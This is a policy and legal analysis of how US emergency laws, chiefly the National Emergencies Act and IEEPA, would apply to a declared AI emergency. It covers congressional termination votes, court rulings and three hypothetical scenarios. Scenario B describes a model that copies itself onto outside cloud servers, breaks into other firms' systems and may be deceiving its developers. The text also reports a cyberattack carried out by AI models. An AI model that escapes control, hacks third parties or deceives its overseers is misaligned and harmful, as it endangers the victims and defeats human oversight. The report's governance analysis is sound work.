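# US Presidential Emergency Powers and the Declaration of an AI Emergency

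## Who decides that an AI emergency exists

Most US emergency powers come from laws that Congress passed in advance so that a president can act when a crisis moves too fast for new legislation. Many of these powers are available only after the president formally declares a national emergency. Congress wrote these laws for wars, foreign sanctions and industrial mobilization. None of them defines an emergency caused by artificial intelligence or assigns an agency to recognize one, so the decision falls to the president by default.

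Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA), only the president can declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate on December 2, 2026, that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress," but his speech had no legal effect. No vote followed it, and the bill he wants, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would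 rather be "safe than sorry," as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Congress can legislate on that precautionary basis without a declared emergency if it has the votes.

A president who declared an AI emergency in a signed proclamation could start using standby powers that day. These are powers already written into law that a president can use only during a declared emergency. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts 137 statutory provisions that grant them. Goitein (2025) writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that some of these provisions let a president shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, or control domestic transportation.

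### The finding and the power

A finding is an official determination that the facts required to use a legal power exist. The statute defines what that power allows. George W. Bush's proclamation of September 14, 2001, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2018), opens with the finding that a national emergency exists because of the attacks on New York and the Pentagon and the continuing threat of more. Bush then lists the sections of military and Coast Guard law that he intends to use, since a president must name the provision that grants a standby power before using it.

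The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the NEA supplies only a process, while other statutes supply the powers. Declaring an emergency therefore gives a president only the powers that those statutes grant. In 2025 Donald Trump took command of the District of Columbia's police under a law that caps such control at 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he said that he would declare a national emergency to keep control. Goitein points out that none of the 137 provisions grants a president any authority over that police force.

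A president who wanted to switch off one company's data center would face the same problem. Declaring the emergency might take an afternoon, but it would be harder to find a statute that covers an American company's computers and fits the facts.

### What each law requires

Three statutes are most relevant to an AI emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) sets the procedure for declaring, continuing and ending national emergencies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president block or regulate dealings in foreign-linked property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets a president direct and fund private industry, and require information from it, for national defense. None of the three defines an AI emergency, and the NEA does not define an emergency of any kind.

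Emergency powers differ a good deal in what a president must establish first. Many standby powers require only a declaration of national emergency, and Diamond (2026) puts their number at nearly 100 in *One Emergency After Another*. One of these, a waiver in the Defense Production Act (DPA), removes the limits on the president's authority to direct investment into domestic industry. Trump used it based on the energy emergency he declared on his first day back in office in January 2025. Because the waiver requires only that a national emergency exist, a president could apparently use it for AI chips or data centers even if the emergency did not concern AI.

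IEEPA is stricter. Besides the declaration, it requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A president who wants to use IEEPA against a new threat must make a new declaration. In August 2023 President Biden declared such an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI, and had the Treasury restrict related American investment in those countries. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts this in *The White House*, a chapter of its report on what agencies could do about AI under existing law. Biden's finding concerned foreign countries' advances, not whether any AI system was itself dangerous.

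Other powers need no emergency declaration. The DPA covers defense needs in "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency," according to the statutory text quoted in a Mercatus Center paper on the act. A president can use it to demand information from companies after deciding that the information is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act. The Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home, and the wartime Alien Enemies Act apply only under certain factual conditions, but neither requires an emergency declaration. The export controls that the government used in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw models don't require one either.

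A president who prefers not to use the word "emergency" can often look for a law that requires a lesser finding, which an agency may then make in a few lines of a letter or order. People who argue publicly over whether AI is an emergency can therefore overlook the decision that binds a company.

### Power from Congress and power from the Constitution

The powers described so far belong to Congress, which has delegated them to the president on conditions. Presidents also claim inherent powers, which they say come from the Constitution and need no statute. The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, and Goitein notes that the Supreme Court has offered little guidance on whether implied ones exist or how far they extend. The Court has been clearer that Congress may limit any of the president's constitutional powers, so long as Congress acts within its own.

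The Center for American Progress takes a broader view. It describes an inherent authority to protect the country from immediate threats under Article II, the part of the Constitution that creates the presidency. It suggests that the White House work out in advance when a president could take military or humanitarian action without Congress to prevent imminent loss of life or damage to property. This claim is still fairly narrow because it is tied to imminent physical danger.

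The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that a president could declare an emergency now, before any disaster, and place government-paid, nonvoting directors on the boards of leading AI companies. These directors could read every internal document on AI development and would report on risks to national security. The order would lapse after a year unless the government renewed it. The obvious obstacle is the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel industry. The essay responds that steel mills did not threaten the existence of the state, and that the directors would be gathering intelligence while the companies stayed in private hands.

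The second answer is better, since reading a company's documents takes less from its owners than running its plants does. The first is weak because a technology's danger affects how badly a president needs a power, but does not supply the approval of Congress, which the essay itself says Truman lacked in the steel case. As a fallback, the essay suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore the Court, as Lincoln defied the chief justice in 1861, but that is no longer an argument about what the law permits.

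### Why the president is the default

The National Emergencies Act authorizes the president to declare a national emergency but sets no test for when one exists. Standby powers take effect only when the president specifically declares an emergency. A senator, a cabinet secretary or an AI company may have better evidence of an emergency, but none of them can declare one.

An emergency declaration is difficult to undo. Courts often treat a direct challenge to one as a political question, which they leave to the elected branches, and Diamond adds that Congress in practice needs two-thirds majorities to end an emergency over a president's veto. Judges have been more willing to consider whether a statute grants the power a president claims. The Supreme Court struck down both Biden's student loan relief and Trump's global tariffs on that ground, without having to decide whether there was an emergency.

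Criteria agreed in advance could narrow the president's discretion without any new law. The Center for American Progress recommended that the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, write down what would trigger emergency action on AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed "red-lines" for activating response plans, along with regular government interviews of staff at AI companies and a hotline for people who see something alarming. Such criteria would help officials recognize a crisis and make it more awkward for a president to ignore one, but they would not force a declaration.

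The president can also decline to declare an emergency. On September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Much of the debate over emergency powers concerns presidents who invent emergencies. With AI, it is at least as easy to imagine that the people who build the systems report a danger and the president, the one official who can declare an emergency, does not believe them.

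### Three scenarios

These laws apply differently to three hypothetical cases. Each involves a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In each case, the outcome depends partly on who controls the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

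In Scenario A, a US company has trained a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and is holding it back while it builds safeguards. An employee copies the weights for a foreign intelligence service. American agencies learn of this from an intercept that they cannot make public; the company's security team has noticed only some odd network traffic. The weights are on rented servers abroad, and analysts expect the foreign service to have the model running within days. The president wants to freeze the assets of everyone involved and impose a security lockdown on the company's data center. Speed matters because nobody can "unrelease" weights once they have spread, as Wasil and colleagues stress in a similar scenario. The threat clearly comes from abroad, but the lockdown would fall on an American company.

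Scenario B involves no foreign enemy. Over a weekend, engineers at a US company discover that a model in internal use has copied itself onto machines at two American cloud providers and broken into other firms' systems. The developer, servers and victims are all American, and only the chips were made overseas. The company's safety team wants everything switched off, but its executives think they have contained the problem and fear losing ground to a competitor. Neither side can tell from the model's answers whether it is deceiving them. The government hears about it from a worried employee and has no evidence of its own. In a loss-of-control case, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so part of this scenario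 has already happened.

In Scenario C, a US company calls the White House to say in confidence that its newest model has sped up the company's AI research tenfold, compared with two- or threefold for the previous model. (The figures come from the loss-of-control scenario in Wasil and colleagues.) The only evidence is the company's internal testing. There has been no damage, no weights are missing, and the company has broken no law. Defense officials want the government to have priority access to the model and the computing power behind it. Other advisers want training stopped until outside evaluators have examined the system. The company is willing to sell access on its usual terms but objects to a halt. The president has perhaps a few weeks to choose, though at the reported pace each week would bring ten weeks' worth of ordinary research. A few weeks is also long enough to ask Congress,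 which makes it harder for the president to argue that there was only time to act alone.

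## The National Emergencies Act: how an emergency is declared, continued and ended

A president who wanted standby powers in any of the three scenarios would start with the National Emergencies Act. Congress passed it in 1976 because old emergencies were still in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a Senate committee set out to study the one declaration it knew to be active, President Truman's from 1950 against "communist imperialism," and found that four were in force. One was President Nixon's 1970 declaration over a postal strike. The act ended the powers based on all four, effective two years later, and set rules for future declarations.

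### From the declaration to the anniversary

The *National Emergencies Act* (1976), in section 1621 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, authorizes the president to declare an emergency for the purposes of any law that grants special powers during one. The president must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress does not have to approve it, and there is no waiting period. A president can also date the emergency from before the proclamation was signed. In proclamations reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President*, Bush on September 14, 2001, dated the emergency from September 11, and Trump on March 13, 2020, dated the Covid-19 emergency from March 1.

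Section 1631 requires a president to name a power before using it, either in the declaration or in an executive order published alongside it or later. Trump's Covid-19 proclamation named a single power, which let the health secretary waive some Medicare, Medicaid and medical-privacy rules. His border proclamation of January 2025 named one power to call up reserve troops and another to carry out military construction. The construction law applies only to an emergency that requires the use of the armed forces, and Trump met that condition by declaring in the proclamation that the border emergency did.

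Since the list of powers can grow, a president could declare an AI emergency and name only one provision at first, then add others as government lawyers found them.

Section 1641 requires the president and the agencies to keep an index of their emergency orders and rules and to send those orders and rules promptly to Congress, in confidence where appropriate. The president must also report what the government has spent on the emergency in each six-month period, within 90 days of the period's end. The reports do not have to show that the threat exists or ever existed. In Scenario A, where the evidence is an intercept that the agencies cannot make public, the president could comply with the whole act without revealing the intercept.

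Under section 1622, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress. The notice can be very short. The reason given in the 2024 renewal of the September 11 emergency was that "the terrorist threat continues." Trump renewed it in September 2026, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Diamond notes that he extended his energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

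A president who lets an emergency lapse can easily declare a similar one later. In May 2020 Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid. The Brennan Center's running list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, shows no renewal or formal termination for it. In August 2026 Trump declared a very similar emergency, which required only a new order.

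### No definition, no standard of proof, no experts

The act doesn't define "emergency." It lets the president declare one for the purposes of laws that mention emergencies, which is circular, and most of those laws don't define the word either. The act also sets no standard of evidence and gives no role to any scientific or technical body. A president need not consult an agency before declaring an emergency, or explain why an agency's advice was wrong.

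Trump's 2019 declaration over the wall on the Mexican border shows how little the act demands. Congress had repeatedly refused to fund the wall. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, Goitein writes, and Trump himself remarked, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Under many ordinary statutes, an official who said that about a required finding would have handed the other side its lawsuit. The National Emergencies Act contains no requirement of need for the remark to contradict.

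Leaving "emergency" undefined has an advantage. Congress in 1976 would have defined it with Soviet missiles and oil embargoes in mind, and that definition might not have covered an AI model that copies itself between cloud providers. But the act could have left the word undefined and still required the president to present evidence or get a second opinion.

Individual statutes sometimes require a determination by a department with relevant expertise, which the act does not. The Covid-19 waivers also depended on a public health emergency declared under a separate law. The health secretary, whose department has medical staff, had declared it six weeks before Trump's proclamation. AI has no equivalent requirement, so a president could declare an AI emergency without consulting anyone who had tested the model.

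### How many powers, and how many emergencies

A declaration by itself creates no power over AI. The Senate amended the 1976 bill to make clear that it gave the president no authority to declare emergencies beyond what existing statutes contained. Published counts of the statutes that grant emergency powers differ.

The Brennan Center once counted 123 powers that may become available when the president declares an emergency, plus 13 that require a declaration by Congress. Goitein more recently counted 137 of the first kind. Adding the 13 gives 150, which is probably why WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, a public radio report, puts the Brennan Center's total at about 150. Many of these powers have never been used. For AI, whether any one of them fits the facts matters more than the total.

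According to Little (2025), the United States has been under at least one national emergency continuously since November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency ever since. Emergencies have accumulated, and about 40 were in force when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

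The Brennan Center's list, current to June 24, 2026, shows at least 45 emergencies in effect. Of these, 44 had an up-to-date renewal and one, over Brazil's prosecution of its former president, was still in its first year. Trump's August order on the electricity grid added another. *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an undated newsletter from The Preamble, counts 48. Totals can differ because the records are inconsistent. For example, the Brennan Center lists Trump's February 2025 tariff orders on Canada, Mexico and China as separate emergencies, but the notes in the U.S. Code treat them as expansions of the border emergency.

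Trump has also declared emergencies faster than his predecessors. Goitein counted nine in the first eight months of Trump's second term. WBHM, using Brennan Center data, reported 11 in Biden's four years, 12 in Obama's eight and 14 in George W. Bush's eight.

Some of the emergencies already in force cover subjects close to AI. One from 2015 covers "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities," one from 2019 covers foreign technology in US communications networks, and one from 2023 covers foreign advances in sensitive technologies. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI amended the cyber emergency, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In Scenario A, where a foreign intelligence service steals model weights, a president might not need to declare a new emergency, because stealing weights through a company's network looks like the sort of conduct the 2015 emergency was meant for, and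 Trump renewed that emergency in March 2026. Amending an old emergency would also attract much less attention than issuing a presidential proclamation with "artificial intelligence" in the title.

### How Congress lost its veto

The 1976 act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both houses but does not go to the president. If every member voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators were enough.

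In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the House could not cancel an executive decision to let a man stay in the country. The Court held this kind of "legislative veto" unconstitutional because Congress must pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president to sign or veto when it changes people's legal rights. A concurrent resolution ending an emergency had the same flaw, since it passes both houses but does not go to the president.

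Congress fixed the act in 1985 by substituting a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference. If majorities in both houses wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, he said, they would reach the same impasse with either kind of resolution. That was true after the Court's ruling, but under the act as written in 1976, the two houses could have ended the emergency without the president's agreement.

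The president who declared an emergency can now veto a resolution to end it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators, who make up about 6 percent of Congress.

The act still helps a majority get a vote on ending an emergency. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a termination resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote. The same deadlines apply in the second chamber, so a resolution should reach the president within 36 days if the two houses agree on the text. Congress copied these deadlines from the War Powers Resolution of 1973, where they were meant to stop opponents from filibustering a measure or holding it in committee. The deadlines don't apply to an attempt to override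 a veto, which follows ordinary procedure.

Either house can vote to set the deadlines aside, and the act expressly recognizes each house's constitutional right to change its own rules at any time. The six-month review is also looser than critics of the House's recent conduct suggest. Each house "shall meet to consider a vote," which Congress has treated as an opportunity rather than an obligation, whereas Reason (2026) calls the review an "unambiguous requirement" and the National Taxpayers Union describes it as a duty to vote every six months. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed Carter's Iran emergency twice in 1980, but the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such review, or of any attempt at termination, for the next 25 years.

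### The record since 2005

A House member introduced the first termination resolution in October 2005. It concerned Bush's proclamation suspending a wage law in the area hit by Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the proclamation 14 days later, just before the committee's 15-day deadline. The record doesn't show whether the approaching vote changed his mind. If it did, this may have been the best result the procedure has produced, even without a vote on the merits.

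The 2019 border emergency was the first real test of Congress's power to end an emergency. The House voted to end it in February and the Senate in March, but Trump vetoed the resolution. Both chambers passed a second resolution in September, and he vetoed that too. Congress failed to override either veto.

Congress has ended one emergency by law, the Covid-19 emergency. The Senate voted to terminate it in March 2022 by 48 to 47 and again that November by 62 to 36, but the House had suspended the expedited procedure for such resolutions and did not act. Control of the House changed in January 2023, and on February 1 it passed its own resolution by 229 to 197. Biden renewed the emergency nine days later. The Senate then passed the House resolution by 68 to 23, and Biden signed it on April 10. The House vote was well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so ending the emergency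 this way depended on Biden's agreement.

Congress has shown little interest in most other emergencies. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five sanctions emergencies, covering Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. None got more than 30 votes.

The tariff emergencies of 2025 produced a longer fight. In April, the Republican-controlled Senate voted to end the Canada emergency. In the last week of October, it voted against three emergencies in three days: those behind the tariffs on Brazil (*US Senate passes bill to terminate Trump tariffs against Brazil*, Senator Kaine's website), the tariffs on Canada (*Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, Senator Kaine's website) and the global tariffs (*Senate Snubs Trump on Trade in Third Anti-Tariff Vote This Week*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

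The House did not vote on any of these resolutions in 2025, because its Republican majority had stopped counting days toward the committee's deadline. A House resolution in March 2025 provided that no day for the rest of that year's session would "constitute a calendar day" under the National Emergencies Act, so the committee's 15 days could not run out. Roll Call (2025) explained that termination resolutions could then die in committee unless members forced them out by a special rule or a discharge petition, which needs a majority of the House. The House adopted similar rules in April and September, according to the index of the Congressional Record. In a November letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2025), Senators Tim Kaine, Ron Wyden and Rand Paul complained that the House had voted four times to let one calendar day run from March to the following January.

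Democrats had suspended the deadlines before, though not by stopping the calendar. In 2019 a Democratic House suspended them for all further resolutions on the border emergency on the day it passed its own. In 2021 it suspended them for a Republican resolution to end the Covid-19 emergency. The sponsor, Paul Gosar, introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House had to adopt a broader rule to cover it too. The House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* lists these orders as precedents.

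The Republican block expired on February 10, 2026. Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend it to August, but three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the extension, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*. The next day the House voted to end the Canada emergency, with six Republicans in favor. None of the tariff votes came near the majority needed to override a veto.

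| Date | Emergency | Vote | Yes | No | Two-thirds of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2019 | Border wall | House, override | 248 | 181 | 286 |
| October 17, 2019 | Border wall | Senate, override | 53 | 36 | 60 |
| April 2025 | Canada tariffs | Senate, termination | 51 | 48 | 66 |
| October 28, 2025 | Brazil tariffs | Senate, termination | 52 | 48 | 67 |
| October 29, 2025 | Canada tariffs | Senate, termination | 50 | 46 | 64 |
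| October 30, 2025 | Global tariffs | Senate, termination | 51 | 47 | 66 |
| February 11, 2026 | Canada tariffs | House, termination | 219 | 211 | 287 |

These numbers may overstate Congress's chances. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two domestic bills that had originally passed by veto-proof margins. Many Republicans switched sides after the president objected. The prospect of a veto also discourages members from voting for termination, since they would anger the president without ending the emergency.

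The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, but the global trade emergency remained in effect, and Trump renewed it in March.

In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) joins others in urging Congress to change the act. One bill, H.R. 3908, would make declarations expire after 20 session days unless Congress approved them.

Even a Congress that wanted to end an AI emergency would probably act too late to affect the critical period. In 2019 the House moved unusually fast, passing its resolution four days after a member introduced it, but 39 days still passed between Trump's declaration and the failed override. The stolen model in Scenario A would be running within days. Ending an emergency also would not undo anything the government had already done under it, such as forcing a company to destroy a model's weights.

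### What an AI declaration would contain

The closest recent model is the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), the August order on the electricity grid. AI already appears in it, as one of the reasons the country depends more heavily on electricity. An AI declaration built on the same plan would need most of the following:

1. A citation of the National Emergencies Act and of at least one other statute that contains an actual power. The grid order relies on IEEPA.
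2. A finding in the words of that other statute. Under IEEPA, this is the finding of a foreign threat. For a statute that requires only a national emergency, one sentence declaring it would do.
3. The action itself, such as a ban on dealings in stolen model weights. The grid order prohibits certain purchases and installations of foreign equipment, and lets the energy secretary order the removal of equipment already in place.
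4. An official to carry it out. The grid order delegates the president's IEEPA powers to the energy secretary, who has 120 days to issue any rules needed. No department has an equally obvious claim to AI. Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security could each make a case.
5. Definitions. The grid order lists the equipment it covers down to circuit breakers and backup generators, and sets a threshold of 69,000 volts for transmission lines. An AI order would have to define a frontier model, perhaps by the computing power used to train it or by what it can do in tests. The choice would decide which companies the order reached.
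6. Arrangements for the reports to Congress.

The president would then send the order to Congress and publish it. The act doesn't require an end date or any conditions for lifting the emergency, though a president could include both. A careful drafter might have the order expire after 60 days unless outside evaluators confirmed the danger. This would add the expert judgment that the act doesn't require, but the president could delete the clause later.

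Scenario A fits this plan fairly well. The finding would describe the theft by a foreign intelligence service, and the action would freeze the assets of those involved. Locking down the American company's data center is harder to justify because it depends on how far IEEPA applies inside the United States.

In Scenario B, the president could declare an emergency over the self-copying model on Sunday night and satisfy every requirement of the National Emergencies Act. But with no foreign enemy involved, the drafters would find it difficult to honestly write the finding that IEEPA requires. They would have to look for another standby power that lets the government switch off a private company's computers, and the declaration would have no effect on the model until they named one.

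Scenario C is unusual because the declaration might give the president a power that doesn't address the problem. An emergency over the company's accelerating research would meet the condition for the Defense Production Act waiver that Trump obtained through his energy emergency. That waiver would help a president fund chips and data centers, but the advisers in this scenario who want training to stop would get no help from it.

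## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act: threats from abroad

The August order on the electricity grid relies on IEEPA, and a president facing a foreign AI threat would probably start with it too. Presidents have used the act mostly for sanctions, to freeze accounts, cancel deals and stop trade. It requires both a threat from abroad and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the president may act only on that property. An American AI company with foreign investors might meet the property requirement without posing a threat from abroad.

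### The text, clause by clause

Under section 1701 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president may use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* only to deal with a threat that is "unusual and extraordinary" and has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States."

The act doesn't define "unusual" or "extraordinary," and presidents have stretched both words, for example by keeping the Iran emergency in effect for decades. "Substantial part" allows a threat to have some American causes, but the act doesn't specify how much must be foreign. A president also doesn't have to describe the threat precisely. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania pointed out that Trump named no adversary or product when he declared the 2019 emergency over communications technology.

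The power itself comes from section 1702. Its main clause is one long sentence with four parts:

1. What the president may do: investigate, block during an investigation, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit.
2. The activity: acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing, exporting or otherwise dealing in property.
3. The property: anything in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest."
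4. The reach: people and property subject to US jurisdiction.

A presidential order barring an American cloud company from renting servers to a Chinese laboratory would fit all four parts of the provision. It would prohibit a transaction, the laboratory would have an interest in the rental contract, and the cloud company would be under US jurisdiction.

IEEPA's power to "direct and compel" applies only to dealings in property with a foreign interest, so it is not a general power to give companies orders. The Supreme Court held in its 2026 tariff ruling that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Blocking property freezes it without changing who owns it. The president can confiscate property under IEEPA only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from the foreign persons, organizations or countries involved.

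The investigative power may be useful for AI because a president can require anyone to produce records of a transaction under oath, which would cover a cloud company's logs of what a foreign customer ran. Section 1702 also shields people from liability in court for what they do "in good faith" in reliance on the act. A cloud company that cut off a customer on the government's orders would therefore have little reason to fear a lawsuit from that customer.

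IEEPA requires the president to explain more than the National Emergencies Act does. Under section 1703, the president must consult Congress beforehand where possible, and must report why he or she believes that the threat is unusual and extraordinary and that the measures are necessary. The report states the president's beliefs, which Congress does not have to accept. If someone sues, the government can show classified evidence to the judge alone, which would help the government in Scenario A, where the evidence is a secret intercept.

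Section 1705 sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The criminal fine is small for a leading AI company, but the civil penalty on a $10 billion computing contract could reach $20 billion, and the prison term would matter to executives.

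### How two exceptions saved TikTok

Section 1702(b) bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, and the import or export of "information or informational materials."

The exception for personal communications dates from 1977. Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted payments for materials from Cuba. In 1994 Congress expanded this exception to cover material "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to the list of examples.

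Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 tested both exceptions. On August 6 he used the 2019 communications emergency against the video app and its Beijing-based owner, ByteDance. He found that China might use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. The Commerce Department then listed five kinds of transaction to be prohibited. One ban would have removed TikTok from American app stores on September 27, and the other four would have cut off hosting and other technical services on November 12.

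In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on the day it was due to take effect. On October 30, Beetlestone blocked the November measures in a separate case brought by three people who made their living on the app. Nichols also blocked those measures on December 7, in a second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* opinion (2020).

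The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies and leaving users alone. Both judges replied that the law also bars the government from regulating users' exchanges "indirectly." Depriving an app of its hosting stops people from exchanging videos, just as banning the videos would. The government also argued that some posts on TikTok were worth money and that all were valuable to TikTok. Nichols answered that a letter is worth something to the mail carrier too, so only value passed between the people communicating counts.

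The government's better argument was that the plaintiffs' reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone" in which a hostile state could dominate American data services. Nichols conceded that there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute's text. Beetlestone said more bluntly that Congress itself had created such a zone in 1988.

The two judges used different tests, and the difference matters for AI. Beetlestone looked at the ban's effect, which would be to stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging material on the app, and treated the government's aim as irrelevant. In December, Nichols looked at the goals officials had put in writing. On his reading, closing a newspaper for smuggling drugs might be lawful under IEEPA, but closing it to stop Russian propaganda would not be. Trump's order and the Commerce memorandum both named propaganda as a target,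 so the ban failed his test too.

Nichols also faulted the Commerce secretary for ignoring an obvious alternative to the ban, a complete sale by ByteDance. The department's own memorandum treated such a sale as a way to remove the risk, and the government was negotiating one, yet the ban would have taken effect even if the sale had gone through.

These were preliminary rulings about who was likely to win. No appeals court settled the question, because President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless it was sold, which the president had probably lacked the power to do under IEEPA. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

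### Are model weights informational materials?

Some companies, including most leading Chinese developers, publish their model weights for anyone to download. If those weights are informational materials, a president can't use IEEPA to keep them out of the country. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the administration reportedly revived a plan to ban Chinese models over cybersecurity concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

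The argument for protection starts with the text. "Information" is a broad word, the list of examples is open-ended, and a downloadable file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense. The list includes CD-ROMs, which commonly carried software in 1994. That year's conference report, which Beetlestone quotes, describes the exception as covering information "without regard to the type."

Published weights are also protected under the reasoning of *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states. The court distinguished mass-produced material, which IEEPA can't be used to restrict, from custom work made for a particular purchaser, which it can. Kimi K3 is mass-produced in this sense, because everyone who downloads it gets the same file. The government once treated published weights differently from secret ones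 too. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the January 2025 export rule on model weights exempted publicly available models, though the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

On the other hand, nearly everything on the statutory list is something that people read, watch or listen to, whereas people load a model's weights onto computers to make the computers do things. That makes weights more like a machine part than a film, and a judge might hesitate to extend a law about magazines and posters to weights that can be used to hack into a bank. The 1994 conference report also describes the protected material as information covered by the First Amendment, and it is disputed whether weights are speech.

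The statute's text favors protection for published weights, since Congress chose general words and later broadened them. But the outcome might depend on how the president explained the ban. Under Nichols's test, an order meant to stop Chinese models from spreading propaganda would look much like the TikTok order. An order aimed at hidden flaws that let a foreign government into American networks would have a better chance in court, because it would target sabotage. The explanation would help less under Beetlestone's test, since Americans would lose access to the model whatever the reason.

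Under the U.S. Code, the exception does not cover exports that are "otherwise controlled" under certain sections of an older export law, or acts that the espionage laws prohibit. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the Commerce Department now treats AI models as controlled technology. If it does, a president could argue that the exception no longer protects their export. But Congress repealed the older sections in 2018, so lawyers could dispute whether controls under the newer law count. None of this applies to imports, so a president may have more power to block the export of an American model than the import of a Chinese one.

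Model outputs such as text, images and video resemble the items on the list much more closely than weights do. But a model usually produces them for one customer, on request, and *Amirnazmi* allows the government to regulate custom-made material. A report that a foreign company ordered from a model could therefore fall outside the protection, though it would probably be protected once published.

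The exception for personal communications is unlikely to do much to protect paid chatbots. TikTok carried messages between its users, but an AI company is itself a party to the conversation, so a subscription looks like a transfer of value between the parties. The exception is more likely to cover a free chatbot, if a conversation with a machine counts as a personal communication.

### The August 2026 grid order as a template

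The White House order of August 26, 2026, shows how a president now uses IEEPA to declare an emergency over a technology. Trump found that the foreign supply of equipment for the bulk-power system, which generates electricity and carries it over long distances, was an unusual and extraordinary threat. His reasons included possible "digital backdoors" that would give a foreign country remote access to the equipment, and the risk that supplies could be cut off. The order does not describe a particular attack. Trump found that the threat exists both in individual transactions and in whole classes of them, which lets officials ban a category without examining each sale.

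The order bans foreign-made equipment only if a foreign country or national has an interest in the property, and an interest in the supply contract is enough. The energy secretary must also determine that the equipment, or an important component or service, comes from a "Covered Foreign Entity" and that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Because the ban depends on these determinations, very little was illegal on the day Trump signed the order.

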